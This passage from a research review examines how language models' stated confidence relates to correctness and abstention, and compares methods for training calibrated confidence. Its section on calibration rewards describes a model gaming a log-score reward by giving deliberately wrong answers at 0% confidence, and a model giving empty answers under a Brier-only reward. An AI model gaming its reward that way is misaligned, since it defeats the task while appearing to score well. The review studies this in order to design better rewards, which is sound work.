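A positive gap means confidence predicts the decision better than it predicts the truth. The study covered four models that answered without written reasoning and four reasoning models, on up to four sets of questions each. The average gap was 0.16 across 46 combinations of model, questions, prompt and confidence format. The gap was 0.015 for corrected token probabilities in the models without reasoning, too small to distinguish from zero.

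A higher AUROC for predicting abstention than for predicting correctness doesn't by itself prove that stated confidence contains anything besides an estimate of correctness. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model gives half its answers a confidence of 0.8 and half 0.6, and abstains on every answer at 0.6. Its confidence predicts abstention perfectly, with an AUROC of 1. But its AUROC for correctness is only about 0.62, because many answers at 0.6 are right and some at 0.8 are wrong. The gap is about 0.38, even though the confidence contains only information about correctness.

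Kumaran recognises this and tries to rule it out. For the four models without reasoning, the analysis subtracts the part of stated confidence that token probability can predict, then tests what remains. The remainder still predicted abstention, with a median AUROC of 0.64, but its median AUROC for correctness was 0.49. In the reverse subtraction, the part of token probability that stated confidence could not predict had a median AUROC of 0.69 for correctness and 0.63 for abstention.

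Kumaran concludes that stated confidence has a component linked to commitment but not to truth. A simpler explanation is that a model may misjudge its chance of being right, then use the same estimate both to state its confidence and to decide whether to commit to an answer or abstain. If the estimate for one answer is too high, the model will overstate its confidence and be more likely to commit. Over many answers, these errors will predict abstention but not correctness, which is the pattern in the remainder. The subtraction therefore can't distinguish a readiness to commit from a mistaken estimate of correctness that the model acts on.

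People show the same ambiguity. Someone who wrongly believes an answer is right will express confidence in it and act on it, and we would still say the confidence was about the answer. Kumaran allows for this, and accepts that stated confidence is a kind of confidence and carries some information about truth, but claims that it is organised more around the model's later behaviour.

Whichever explanation is right, a user who can see token probabilities gains very little from also knowing the stated confidence of the models without reasoning, at least on these questions. Of the variation in correctness that the study's measures explained, the stated measures alone accounted for a median of 2%, while token probability alone accounted for 42% to 87%.

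Stated confidence was more useful in reasoning models. It identified right answers better than token probability did in four of the seven combinations of model and question set where the study could compare the two. By the time a reasoning model writes its final answer, it has usually settled on one option, so the probability of that option is nearly always close to 1 and carries little information. Stated confidence still predicted abstention better than correctness in 15 of 16 combinations of reasoning model and question set.

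#### Evidence from the activations

The study also probed Gemma 4 31B just after it answered, before any mention of abstaining. One probe predicted whether the model would later commit to its answer or abstain, with an AUROC of 0.94. Another predicted whether the answer was correct, with an AUROC of only 0.66. Combining both forms of stated confidence with token probability predicted the decision with an AUROC about 0.12 lower than the first probe's. A probe for the decision at the end of the question, before the options and the answer, reached only 0.68.

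The activations after the answer therefore contain information that predicts the later decision. This fits the earlier finding by Kumaran and colleagues that part of Gemma 3's stated confidence is already stored there. But the decision may not have been made by that point, since any information that later affects it could help a probe predict it.

A steering experiment addressed part of the difficulty in the abstention study. Kumaran took the 100 answers with the highest stated confidence and the 100 with the lowest, and calculated a direction from the activations after the answer, when the model could not yet abstain. The experiment used only the part of this direction at right angles to an equivalent direction for token probability. Steering Gemma 4 towards low confidence made it abstain more often. Steering it towards high confidence had a smaller effect, perhaps because Gemma 4 seldom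 abstained anyway.

This is better evidence that stated confidence and abstention share an internal cause, because the researchers didn't use abstention to define the direction. It comes from 200 test questions and one model. In Gemma 3, the directions for stated confidence and token probability were too similar to separate, so they didn't repeat the experiment there.

#### How this fits with the earlier results

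Stated confidence predicted correctness much better in some of the studies described earlier. Its AUROCs for correctness were above 0.93 on Meyer and colleagues' trivia questions, but never above 0.77 in Kumaran's study. Because AUROC can't exceed 1, the AUROC for abstention on the trivia questions could have been higher by less than 0.07, which rules out a gap of 0.16.

The two studies don't contradict each other, because they used different models, questions and answer formats. In Kumaran's study, the models without reasoning had to choose immediately among plausible options, and the questions were hard for them. Meyer and colleagues used newer models that got more than 90% of the questions right. We don't know whether such models' stated confidence is still more closely linked to commitment once it has become a good guide to truth, so it would be useful to run the commitment test on them.

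An operator may also want to predict what a model will do. If a company lets a model pass difficult questions to its staff, the model's stated confidence may help predict how many it will pass on. But success at predicting the model's choices is weak evidence of success at judging its answers, and vice versa.

### Hedging words with unstable meanings

Models often hedge with words such as "probably" or "I think" without being asked how confident they are. Yona and colleagues found that these words match a model's internal confidence poorly when researchers interpret them as people do, and later studies, including MetaFaith, found the same. MetaFaith also introduced system prompts that ask the model to reflect on its uncertainty.

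Liu and Cohan's May 2026 test let each model use words like "probably" in its own way, but the meanings of those words still changed from one set of questions to another. For 11 of the 13 models, the average internal confidence behind a phrase tended to be higher on sets of questions where the model was more accurate, with correlations of at least 0.3 (0.63 for GPT-5). The same "probably" may therefore go with greater internal confidence on easy questions than on hard ones.

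For some models, the order of the phrases was much less stable without unhedged sentences in the comparison. When Liu and Cohan removed those sentences, the average correlation between Qwen3-32B's rankings on different sets of questions fell from 0.88 to 0.27, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's fell from 0.86 to 0.39. Qwen3-1.7B's correlation barely changed (0.77 and 0.78).

Stability can also be misleading. Gemini 3.1 Pro's hedges were consistent mainly because they conveyed little. It had the smallest errors when Liu and Cohan used a phrase's average to predict internal confidence, at 0.08 on the same set of questions and 0.12 on a different one. But its phrases all had similar averages, so a prediction that ignored the phrase would have done nearly as well.

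All of these studies measure internal confidence by how often a model's sampled answers agree, so they count a hedge as unfaithful when the model repeats the same false answer every time. But that hedge is still a useful warning, and it may reflect uncertainty inside the model that doesn't appear in its repeated answers. Low faithfulness therefore shows that stated confidence and sampling agreement differ, and a reader still needs the correct answers to know which to trust.

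A reader can treat a hedge as a reason to check an answer, but shouldn't assign the hedge a fixed probability. Anyone who wants to turn "likely" into a number has to measure how often answers the model calls "likely" are right, and measure again when the subject changes.

### Do models need introspection?

Some researchers ask whether models can introspect, that is, detect and report their own internal states. This is a harder standard for a stated confidence to meet than being useful evidence. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) argue in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that a test of introspection should meet two conditions. The first is privileged access, which means the report must depend on something in the model that an outsider couldn't work out from the input alone. The second is second-order computation, which means the model must represent something about its own representations, not just use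 them.

They re-examined three experiments that seemed to show introspection. In one, Ji-An and colleagues had a model read short descriptions of behaviour, such as "I told my baby I loved her when she cried", and calculated a label for each from the model's activations. They then showed the model some labelled examples and asked it to label new ones. The model did better than chance, which Ji-An and colleagues took as a sign that it could monitor its activations.

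Singh and colleagues trained simple classifiers on only the initial representations of the input tokens, before the model had processed them. On one version of the task, the classifiers matched or exceeded the model's own accuracy. In another version, the researchers made the labels depend on an arbitrary direction in the activations, unrelated to the meaning of the sentences. The model's accuracy then fell to roughly what it would get by always choosing the more common label. In the first version, the model had probably learned to recognise a pattern in the sentences.

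The second experiment concerned conflicts between a model's knowledge and its prompt, such as a prompt that gives Rome as the capital of France. The model had to predict which of three groups described the strength of its internal "belief" in one answer. For the correct answer, Llama 3 70B chose the right group 46% of the time, while a classifier given only "France" and "Rome" did so 50% of the time.

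The third experiment, by Jack Lindsey of Anthropic, avoided this problem. Lindsey added directions for particular concepts to the activations of Claude models and asked whether they noticed anything. The models sometimes reported noticing something, although the text contained no clue to the change. But altering a model's activations also puts it in an unusual state, so it might detect that something is unusual without detecting the alteration itself. Singh and colleagues therefore added trials that used the prompt, rather than altered activations, to push the model towards a concept. The four open models they tested often reported an alteration in these trials too. Singh and colleagues could not test the Claude models that Lindsey had used.

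These results matter less for stated confidence than they might seem to. Singh and colleagues point out that a rule could print "my activations were altered" whenever the activations became unusually large. The rule would not monitor itself in any richer sense, but it would detect alterations reliably, which is enough for someone who only wants to detect them. Stated confidence could likewise identify errors even if it came from an ordinary computation about the question and answer, with no second-order representation.

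A practical version of the privileged-access condition is to test whether stated confidence predicts errors better than signals that are easier to obtain, such as the question alone. If it doesn't, there is no reason to ask the model for its confidence. In the abstention study, confidence predicted whether GPT-4o would abstain much better than question difficulty did. A test of stated confidence as evidence should also compare how well the two predict whether answers are correct.

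### Reports with no outside check

A number that a model states can depend on its internal state and still be a poor measure of that state. In *Don't Ask*, Martorell and Bianchi (2026) asked eight models with 1 to 27 billion parameters to rate how happy, interested, focused and impulsive they were, from 0 to 9. Each model had 100 ten-turn conversations. The researchers added a rating question after each turn, then removed it before the conversation continued. They also trained a probe for each state by comparing the model's activations when a system prompt told it to be, for example, happy or sad.

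The ratings were only weakly related to the probes' values before the question. The relationship was consistent only for happiness, where a one-standard-deviation rise in the probe's value went with a rise of 0.05 to 0.18 standard deviations in the rating, depending on the model. Over the ten turns, the ratings for happiness, interest and focus rose on average while the probes' values fell.

The relationship was stronger after the question, but the question had changed what the probes measured, moving their values by a median of about three standard deviations. A question about the length of the previous response moved them just as far, so the change did not depend on asking about feelings.

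The ratings depended partly on these activations, since steering a model along a probe's direction changed the corresponding rating as expected in 25 of 32 combinations of model and state. But after the question, the rating was most closely related to its own probe in only nine of the 32, and chance alone would give eight because there were four probes. Another comparison found a slight preference for the correct probe. Larger models did no better. A happiness rating can therefore respond to the model's internal state without being a good measure of happiness.

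Such a test is hard to improve on because there is no independent record of how happy a model was, and the probe is only a substitute for one. Martorell and Bianchi checked that the probe's reading changed when a model was told to sound happy, and that steering the model along the probe's direction made its responses seem happier to another model. But if the rating and the probe disagree, either could be wrong, or the model might have no state that could properly be called happiness.

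Confidence in an answer has two advantages. First, an evaluator can check the answer against a key without any theory of what happens inside the model. The evaluator can repeat this over thousands of questions, compare the confidence with signals that take less compute, and find where the confidence fails. Second, the answer already exists when the evaluator asks about it. Asking may change the model's activations, and so the number it writes, but it can't change whether "Michio Sugeno" is correct.

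These advantages depend on having an answer to check. A probability that a new drug will work can be checked only after a trial, and a prediction about the distant future may never be checked. Without an answer, an evaluator has to assume that the model's record on questions with known answers also applies to questions without them. That assumption is safer for a new drug similar to ones already tested than for a kind of question whose answers nobody has ever been able to check.

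## How can models be trained to report better confidence?

The easiest way to improve a model's stated confidence is to adjust it afterwards without retraining the model, like reading a forecaster's 30% chance of rain as 20%. Training takes more work, but it can also change which answers get higher confidence.

### Correcting the numbers afterwards

Temperature scaling divides a model's logits by a constant, T, before converting them into probabilities. For a single confidence q, the logit is ln(q/(1 − q)), so the corrected confidence q′ satisfies:

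ln(q′/(1 − q′)) = ln(q/(1 − q)) / T

An evaluator usually chooses the T that gives the best log score on a separate set of marked answers. With T = 2, a confidence of 0.99 becomes 0.91, 0.9 becomes 0.75 and 0.6 becomes 0.55. In 2017, Guo and colleagues found that adjusting this one constant removed most of the miscalibration from many of their image networks.

Temperature scaling applied to a single confidence in this way can move it towards 0.5 but never past it. The model that estimated its chances of settling 87 conjectures never stated less than 0.5, yet it settled only about 10% of them. However large T was, the model's average confidence after scaling would still be at least 0.5.

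Isotonic regression is more flexible. It replaces each level of confidence with the share of answers that were right at that level. If the share falls as confidence rises, it merges neighbouring levels until the share no longer falls. In the conjecture study, the shares solved in the five groups, from lowest to highest confidence, were 0.048, 0.053, 0.176, 0.375 and 0. The share falls between the last two groups, so the method merges them into one group of nine problems, of which the model solved three. A new conjecture with a stated probability of 0.85 would then get a corrected probability of 0.33. This is much more realistic, but it is based on only nine problems.

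Neither method can improve ranking much. AUROC compares right and wrong answers in pairs, and a correction that never falls as confidence rises can't reverse the order of any pair. At most, isotonic regression can turn a wrongly ordered pair into a tie. In the scoring example, it would give all ten of Model A's answers 0.6, making Model A identical to Model B. The numbers would then be calibrated but wouldn't help anyone choose which answers to trust. GPT-4o had nearly this problem in the abstention study, where correction almost eliminated its ECE but left its AUROC close to chance.

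### Supervised training

Lin and colleagues (2022) made an early attempt to train the model itself, using GPT-3. They labelled each arithmetic answer with the model's accuracy on that type of problem. Li, Wu and colleagues (2025) object in *ConfTuner* that such labels treat all the questions in a group as equally hard. Subtractions with the same number of digits may be almost equally hard, but trivia questions have no obvious groups.

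Their own method, ConfTuner, needs only a mark of right or wrong for each answer. It works as follows:

1. The model answers a question, and software marks the answer.
2. The prompt asks for a confidence from 0 to 100. The software reads the token probability of each of the 101 numbers and rescales these probabilities to add up to 1.
3. Training adjusts the model to lower the average squared error over all 101 numbers.

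If qᵢ is the probability of writing the number i, and y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the loss is:

loss = Σ qᵢ (y − i/100)²

Suppose the model has a 70% chance of writing "90" and a 30% chance of writing "30". If the answer is wrong, the loss is 0.7 × 0.81 + 0.3 × 0.09, or about 0.59, and training makes "90" less likely. If the answer is right, the loss is about 0.15, and training makes "90" more likely.

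For answers with the same chance p of being right, each number i has an expected Brier score, and the expected loss is the average of these scores weighted by qᵢ, the probability that the model writes i. This average is lowest when the model always writes the number with the lowest expected score, which is the one closest to p. If p is two-thirds, that number is "67".

Li and colleagues trained three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from more than one passage. They tested the models on HotpotQA and on four question sets not used in training (GSM8K, TriviaQA, StrategyQA and TruthfulQA). The last two columns are averages over these four sets, calculated from the published figures.

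| Model | ECE on HotpotQA, before | After | ECE on other sets, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.480 | 0.041 | 0.226 | 0.125 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.631 | 0.421 | 0.315 | 0.254 |
| Ministral-8B | 0.677 | 0.103 | 0.380 | 0.210 |

Training with a proper scoring rule doesn't guarantee calibration. Qwen's calibration error was still above 0.4 on the kind of question it had trained on. The rule determines which confidence would score best, but the model may still be far from reporting that confidence when training ends. Qwen was also the exception in comparisons between ConfTuner and other methods, because on two of the four new datasets at least one other method gave it a lower ECE.

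Steyvers, Belem and Smyth (2025), in *Improving Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Language Models*, used repeated answers to create confidence labels for training. They asked GPT-4.1-mini and Llama-3.1-70B each training question many times and measured how often the most common answer appeared. This agreement is not itself a probability of being right, so they converted it into one by checking how accurate answers with that level of agreement were. A model trained on these labels can state a confidence after answering only once.

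For GPT-4.1-mini on new GSM8K problems, ECE fell from 0.75 to 0.04 and AUROC rose from 0.53 to 0.76. The initial ECE was unusually high. An overconfident model with an ECE of 0.75 can get at most a quarter of its answers right, and this one probably did so poorly because it had to give a numerical answer without showing any working.

The study's main question was whether training on one confidence task improves performance on another. In the rating task, the model answers a question and states its confidence from 0 to 1. In the comparison task, it sees two questions and chooses the one it is more likely to answer correctly. Both tasks seem to require estimating how likely an answer is to be right, so training on one should help with the other.

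For the most part, it did not. The table shows the AUROC of GPT-4.1-mini's ratings on three sets of questions the model was not trained on: common misconceptions (TruthfulQA), medical cases (MetaMedQA) and legal reasoning (LegalBench).

| Questions | Before training | Trained on ratings | Trained on comparisons | Trained on both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.63 | 0.76 |
| MetaMedQA | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.79 |
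| LegalBench | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.58 | 0.66 |

Training on comparisons did not improve the ratings. Training on ratings made GPT-4.1-mini significantly better at choosing the question it would get right, but on only one of the three sets, the medical one. Training on both tasks gave the best ratings for both models, but it made Llama slightly worse at comparisons than training on comparisons alone.

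Improvements in calibration did not always carry over to new subjects. After GPT-4.1-mini was trained on ratings, its expected calibration error (ECE) fell on the medical and legal questions but rose from 0.10 to 0.18 on TruthfulQA.

### Adding confidence to the reward

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) rewards right answers whatever confidence the model states. Damani and colleagues change the reward to include it. Their method, reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), subtracts the squared error of the confidence:

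reward = y − (q − y)²

Here y is again 1 or 0, and q is the stated confidence. At 90% confidence, a right answer scores 0.99 and a wrong one scores −0.81. At 10%, a right answer scores 0.19 and a wrong one scores −0.01.

It is not obvious that this reward is safe, because a model might earn more by giving bad answers with low confidence than by attempting good ones. To check, suppose an answer has a chance p of being right. The expected squared error of the confidence is (q − p)² + p(1 − p), as in the proof that the Brier score is proper. The expected reward is therefore:

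p − (q − p)² − p(1 − p) = p² − (q − p)²

The second term is zero when the model states q = p, which leaves p². Because p² grows with p, the best policy is to give the answer most likely to be right and state its true probability. If one answer has a 60% chance of being right and another has 40%, stating those probabilities earns an average of 0.36 for the first and 0.16 for the second. Stating 100% for the first would earn an average of only 0.20.

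The log score is also a proper scoring rule, but it doesn't work here. Subtracting it from the reward for a right answer gives an expected reward, with accurate confidence, of:

p + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p)

An answer that is certain to be wrong, stated at 0% confidence, earns 0. An answer with a 50% chance of being right, stated at 50%, earns 0.5 − 0.69 on average, or about −0.19. The model therefore earns more by giving the wrong answer, unless it has another with at least a 65% chance of being right.

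A larger reward for right answers reduces the incentive to give a wrong answer deliberately. If a right answer earns 5 points instead of 1, a deliberate error scores higher on average only when the best answer has less than about a 2% chance of being right. No finite reward removes the incentive completely, because the log score's penalty has no upper limit.

Damani and colleagues confirmed this with a guessing game. The model saw up to five draws from an unknown distribution over five options and had to predict the next draw. It could also reply "−1", which was always wrong, and state 0% confidence. Under the log version of the reward, the model soon replied "−1" to nearly everything. Its accuracy was 0, but its Brier score and ECE were also 0, the best possible score on both measures. Under the Brier version, it kept guessing, with 34.4% accuracy and an ECE of 0.02. However, when they trained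 a model on HotpotQA with the log version, it did not resort to deliberately wrong answers, and its accuracy was 59.5%.

Dropping the reward for right answers altogether was worse. A model trained on HotpotQA with a reward based only on the Brier score gave empty or trivial answers with 0% confidence and got nothing right. If an answer has probability p of being right and the model reports p as its confidence, the expected reward is −p(1 − p). This is highest, at 0, when the answer is certain to be right or certain to be wrong, and it is much easier to give an answer that is certain to be wrong.

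### Results on HotpotQA and elsewhere

The main experiments trained the base model of Qwen2.5-7B. Each of the 20,000 training questions came with eight paragraphs. A third of the questions included both paragraphs needed for the answer, a third included one and a third included neither, so the model often had to answer without enough evidence. It wrote its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of what might be wrong with the answer and finally its confidence in the answer. During training, it wrote 32 such replies to each question.

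The researchers tested the trained models on 1,000 new HotpotQA questions with both paragraphs present, and on six other datasets covering trivia, mathematics, science and common sense. The table compares RLCR with the base model, with RLVR, and with RLVR plus a classifier, which is a second model of the same size that reads the first model's solution and predicts whether it is right.

| Method | HotpotQA accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Other sets, accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
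|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| RLVR | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| RLVR with classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

On HotpotQA, RLCR's accuracy was 0.9 points below RLVR's, a difference that could easily be due to chance with 1,000 questions, but its confidence was far better calibrated. RLVR's ECE of 0.37 is what a model with 63% accuracy would get if it always stated 100% confidence, and most of RLVR's stated confidences were above 90%.

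On the other sets, the RLVR model was worse calibrated than the base model, while RLCR roughly halved the base model's error, to an average of 0.21, which is still large. The results differed between sets. On CommonsenseQA, for example, the RLVR model looked well calibrated because it always stated a confidence between 85% and 100%, and every method got about 90% of the questions right.

The written analysis accounts for part of the gain. Without it, the RLCR model's ECE rose to 0.09 on HotpotQA and 0.26 elsewhere, but its replies on HotpotQA were less than half as long. Asking the RLVR model to write the same analysis lowered its ECE only to 0.34 on HotpotQA and 0.39 elsewhere. The reward therefore accounts for most of the gain, and a developer who wants short replies can leave out the analysis.

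Damani and colleagues also trained a model with a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0.5 for "I don't know" and 0 for a wrong answer, similar to the grading that Kalai and colleagues propose. When they then told the model never to decline, its stated confidence had an ECE of 0.31 on HotpotQA. Such a reward trains a model only to judge whether its chance of being right is above one-half, so it gives little incentive to distinguish 60% from 95%.

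In mathematics, RLCR had less of an advantage. Its ECE was 0.10, compared with 0.26 for RLVR, but the classifier matched it on ECE and had a higher AUROC, at 0.78 compared with 0.67. The researchers also tried training the model on 500 examples of careful analysis, written by DeepSeek-R1, before starting RLCR. This raised AUROC to 0.78, but accuracy on other subjects fell to 43.8%, compared with 50.9% for plain RLCR. The model often found the right answer in its reasoning and then wrote an unrelated number as its final answer. Adding a warning about this to the prompt raised accuracy to 49.8%.

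#### Does the reward cost accuracy?

The proof shows that the reward favours the best available answer, but not how quickly a model will learn to find it. Under RLVR, a right answer always earns 1 point more than a wrong one. Under RLCR, the difference is 2q, so at 10% confidence a right answer earns only 0.2 more. RLCR therefore gives a weaker reward for improving on hard questions, which may slow learning where the model has most to learn.

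Later comparisons found that some models were less accurate when trained with RLCR than with RLVR. Lee and Lee (2026), in *RL-ARC*, trained three models on mathematics with each reward and tested them on similar problems. Accuracy with RLCR was 0.6 percentage points lower for Qwen3-8B, 2.0 points lower for Qwen2.5-7B, and 7.4 points lower (52.1% against 59.5%) for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output. On other subjects, though, the same Llama model was slightly more accurate with RLCR.

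### Choosing answers by confidence

Better confidence can also make a model more accurate without further training. A common method is to draw several answers to a question and take the most frequent one. Damani and colleagues instead weight each vote by its stated confidence, as in one of the rules Xiong and colleagues tested. Suppose a model answers the question about the 2010 Rosenblatt award five times. It answers Hopfield three times, with confidences of 15%, 20% and 25%, and Sugeno twice, with confidences of 60% and 70%. Hopfield wins a simple vote by three to two, but Sugeno wins the weighted vote by 130 to 60.

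With the RLCR model trained on HotpotQA, the weighted vote was more accurate on average across seven sets of questions than a simple vote, choosing the single most confident answer, or weighting votes by token probability. All the methods improved as the number of answers grew.

The weighted vote can help only if the model gives different confidence to different answers to the same question. The untrained models in Xia and colleagues' study gave nearly the same confidence to every answer to a question. The RLCR model's confidence varied more between different solutions to a question than between repeated analyses of one solution, so some of the variation reflected the solution itself.

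The RLCR model's confidences were also more consistent with each other than the RLVR model's. When only one answer to a question can be right, the confidences in the different answers should add up to no more than 100%. For the RLCR model, they added up to about 100% on HotpotQA. On other datasets the total was often higher, but still closer to 100% than the RLVR model's.

### Learning to use low numbers

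Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) point out in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* that this kind of training is hindered because reinforcement learning can reward only what a model writes, and most models rarely write a low confidence. They drew ten answers to each problem in a large set of mathematics problems from Qwen3-8B, Gemma4-E2B and OLMo3-7B. Fewer than 5% of the stated confidences were below 50%, and even wrong answers mostly came with high confidence.

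Training pushes the model towards or away from each confidence number in proportion to how often the model already writes it. Suppose an answer has a 30% chance of being right, and the model writes "95%" in 99 replies out of 100 and "30%" in the other. The expected reward is 0.42 higher for "30%", but the push towards it is only 0.01 × 0.99 × 0.42, or about 0.004. If the model wrote the two numbers equally often, the push would be 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.42, about 25 times as strong. A sample of 32 replies would include no "30%" about 72% of the time.

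After RLCR training, Qwen3-8B still gave only a few different confidence values, all of them high. Its accuracy was 39.1% lower on a hard set of mathematics problems than on an easier one, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower. Wang and colleagues also report that AUROC did not improve during RLCR training. In their final tests, however, average AUROC on mathematics rose from 0.719 before RLCR to 0.824 after it. The concentration of high values seems to limit the model's learning without preventing it.

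CalibSFT is a round of supervised training before reinforcement learning. The model answers each training question 50 times, and each answer gets a target confidence halfway between the share of the 50 that were right and its own score, which is 1 if it was right and 0 if it was wrong. If 30 of the 50 are right, the right answers get a target of 0.8 and the wrong ones get 0.3. The average target is 0.6, which matches the model's success rate on the question.

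Without adjustment, 61% of the targets would be 0 or 1, because the model is always right or always wrong on many questions. The researchers therefore train on an equal number of answers for each target value. The model learns to write the confidence from all of these answers, but it learns the reasoning only from the correct ones.

They tested CalibSFT before each of five methods of reinforcement learning. For RLCR with Qwen3-8B, the results were:

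| Method | ECE, mathematics | AUROC | ECE, other subjects | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 0.344 | 0.719 | 0.469 | 0.657 |
| CalibSFT only | 0.142 | 0.799 | 0.255 | 0.612 |
| RLCR only | 0.145 | 0.824 | 0.312 | 0.694 |
| CalibSFT, then RLCR | 0.086 | 0.863 | 0.182 | 0.713 |

Accuracy also rose slightly when CalibSFT came before RLCR. CalibSFT alone made the ranking worse on other subjects even though it nearly halved ECE. A model can therefore learn to state lower confidence on unfamiliar questions without learning which of its answers are more likely to be wrong.

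#### A failed experiment on Gemma 3 4B

Cacioli found that supervised training can go badly wrong without examples of low confidence. He preregistered the experiment, including the result that would make him stop. Gemma 3 4B answered each of 2,000 trivia questions ten times. The target confidence for each question ranged from 5% if none of the answers were right to 95% if all ten were. Under the plan, the training set included only questions whose most common answer was right, to avoid teaching the model false answers.

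The training lowered the AUROC of stated confidence on new trivia questions from 0.554 to 0.509 and accuracy from 57.2% to 49.6%, which counted as a negative result under the registered rules. The filter had removed nearly all the examples with low confidence targets, so the model could fit its training data by writing "95%" every time.

Cacioli then repeated the training with all 2,000 questions, a run that was not in the plan. AUROC on new questions rose to 0.774, while a control trained on shuffled targets stayed at chance. But the model now stated almost no confidence levels except 5% and 95%. Answers given 5% confidence were right 22.3% of the time and those given 95% were right 77.1% of the time, which gives an ECE of about 0.18. Accuracy was again about 7.5 points lower than before training.

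The two values probably reflect the training targets. For 85% of the training questions, the model had got either none or all of its ten answers right, so intermediate targets were rare. Wang and colleagues found the same imbalance and corrected it by choosing equal numbers of examples with each target. Teaching the model incorrect answers along with their low targets may also have reduced accuracy, but accuracy fell just as much with the filtered training, so this can't be the only cause.

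In the second attempt, accuracy on MMLU, which was not part of the training, rose from 54.2% to 77.4%. Training on confidence in trivia answers is unlikely to have added so much knowledge of other subjects. The trained model also wrote its answers in a different format, which may have helped it use knowledge it already had. Cacioli lists this as one of several possible explanations and says the result needs replication.

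### Separate confidence for the reasoning

Lee and Lee argue that RLCR overlooks the quality of the reasoning, since a model can reach a right answer through a mistake. Their method, RL-ARC, asks for two numbers, one for confidence in the reasoning (r) and one for confidence in the answer (q). It takes the RLCR reward and subtracts a further penalty:

- for a right answer, λ₁(q − r)², which discourages a gap between the two numbers
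- for a wrong answer, λ₂r², which discourages high confidence in the reasoning

λ₁ and λ₂ set the size of the penalties. On subjects outside the training data, the results were:

| Model | RLCR, ECE | RL-ARC, ECE | RLCR, AUROC | RL-ARC, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.22 | 0.17 | 0.66 | 0.69 |
| Llama-8B | 0.28 | 0.19 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

RL-ARC was also more accurate than RLCR in all three models, and it recovered more than half of the accuracy Llama had lost on mathematics.

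The lower ECE may result from a general reduction in stated confidence. With both penalties, the expected reward is highest when the model states slightly lower confidence than is justified. For example, if an answer has a 60% chance of being right and λ₁ and λ₂ are both 0.5, the best response is to state about 54% for the answer and 32% for the reasoning. Since these models are overconfident on unfamiliar subjects, any general reduction will lower their ECE there. The unchanged AUROC of Qwen2.5-7B and Llama fits this explanation. Qwen3-8B's AUROC rose a little, so its gain may include better ranking.

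An experiment with Qwen2.5-7B that used one penalty at a time also supports this. Using only the penalty for wrong answers gave an ECE of 0.15, slightly better than using both penalties. Using only the penalty for right answers gave 0.21, about the same as RLCR.

Other methods train reasoning and confidence in separate stages. The developer first trains the model to answer well, then trains only the part of the reply that states the confidence, so that the calibration score doesn't reward worse answers.

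The evidence is mixed on whether training confidence in a separate stage works better than joint training. Damani and colleagues started from their RLVR model, trained only the analysis and the confidence, and got an AUROC of 0.57 and an ECE of 0.25 on the other six sets. RLCR, trained jointly, got 0.68 and 0.21. But in Wang and colleagues' tests on other subjects, ReDoubt, another two-stage method, had an ECE of 0.24, compared with 0.31 for RLCR, and about the same AUROC. The two comparisons used different models and different training questions, and either difference could explain the disagreement.

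### A better estimate or better expression?

Training might improve a model's stated confidence by improving its internal estimate of whether an answer is right, or by making the model better at putting an existing estimate into words. If training does only the second, stated confidence can't become more informative than the signals already inside the model.

Much of the gain from supervised training seems to come from teaching the model to express information it already has about whether its answers are right. Before Cacioli trained Gemma 3 4B, probes of its activations predicted right answers with an AUROC between 0.62 and 0.84, depending on the layer and token, while its stated confidence had an AUROC of only 0.554. After the second round of training, stated confidence reached 0.774, within the probes' original range. Miao and Ungar's steering experiment supports the same view because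 it improved calibration by using an existing signal, without retraining the model.

Training on ratings did not improve comparisons, or vice versa. This is further evidence that the training did not improve a shared internal estimate, since a better estimate should have helped with both tasks. Steyvers and colleagues conclude that the model learns two distinct routines, but it could still have a single estimate and learn separately how to express it in each task.

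Models can apply what they learn about expressing confidence to a different set of words. Li and colleagues trained models to write percentages, then asked them for "high", "medium" or "low" confidence. The trained models still ranked their answers better than untrained ones did. Models seem to adapt to a new scale more easily than to a new task.

The evidence on whether RLCR improves the confidence estimate itself varies between question sets. On HotpotQA, the token probability of the RLVR model's answers separated right answers from wrong ones slightly better than RLCR's stated confidence did. The RLVR model therefore already had a signal at least as good without any reward for confidence, even though its stated confidence was useless. On the other six sets, the best signal obtained from the RLVR model or its solutions had an AUROC of 0.60, compared with 0.68 for RLCR. This could mean that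 RLCR improved the estimate, but RLCR also changed the answers, which may have made errors easier to recognise.

Writing an analysis can improve a model's confidence estimate, because the model can look for mistakes before choosing a number. To test whether the analysis contained new information, Damani and colleagues trained classifiers to predict from the written output alone whether an answer was correct. One set read the RLVR model's solutions, and the other read the RLCR model's solutions and analyses with the confidence removed. Classifiers with 0.5 or 1.5 billion parameters did better with the analyses. With 7 billion, the two sets did about equally well, so a large enough classifier could find the same warning signs in the solution alone. The analysis seems mainly to make existing information easier to use.

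Training on confidence may also change how carefully a model works. *Verbalized Confidence Triggers Self-Verification* (Jang, Choi and colleagues) describes a model trained only to state a confidence score, with no examples of checking. The model nevertheless began to write longer replies in which it checked its work when its confidence was low, and shorter replies when its confidence was high. Its accuracy and calibration both improved. If a model gains new evidence by checking, its confidence estimate improves, as well as how it expresses that estimate.

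A more direct test would train probes on the same model before and after confidence training, using a fixed set of answers. If stated confidence improved but the probes did not, the training would have improved only how the model expresses its confidence. None of these experiments made that comparison. The result would matter most for false answers that a model repeats every time. If nothing in the model's activations distinguishes these from true answers, expressing confidence better can't reveal that they are false, and the model would need new information or a way to check its work.

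## Do confidence estimates improve decisions by machines and by people?

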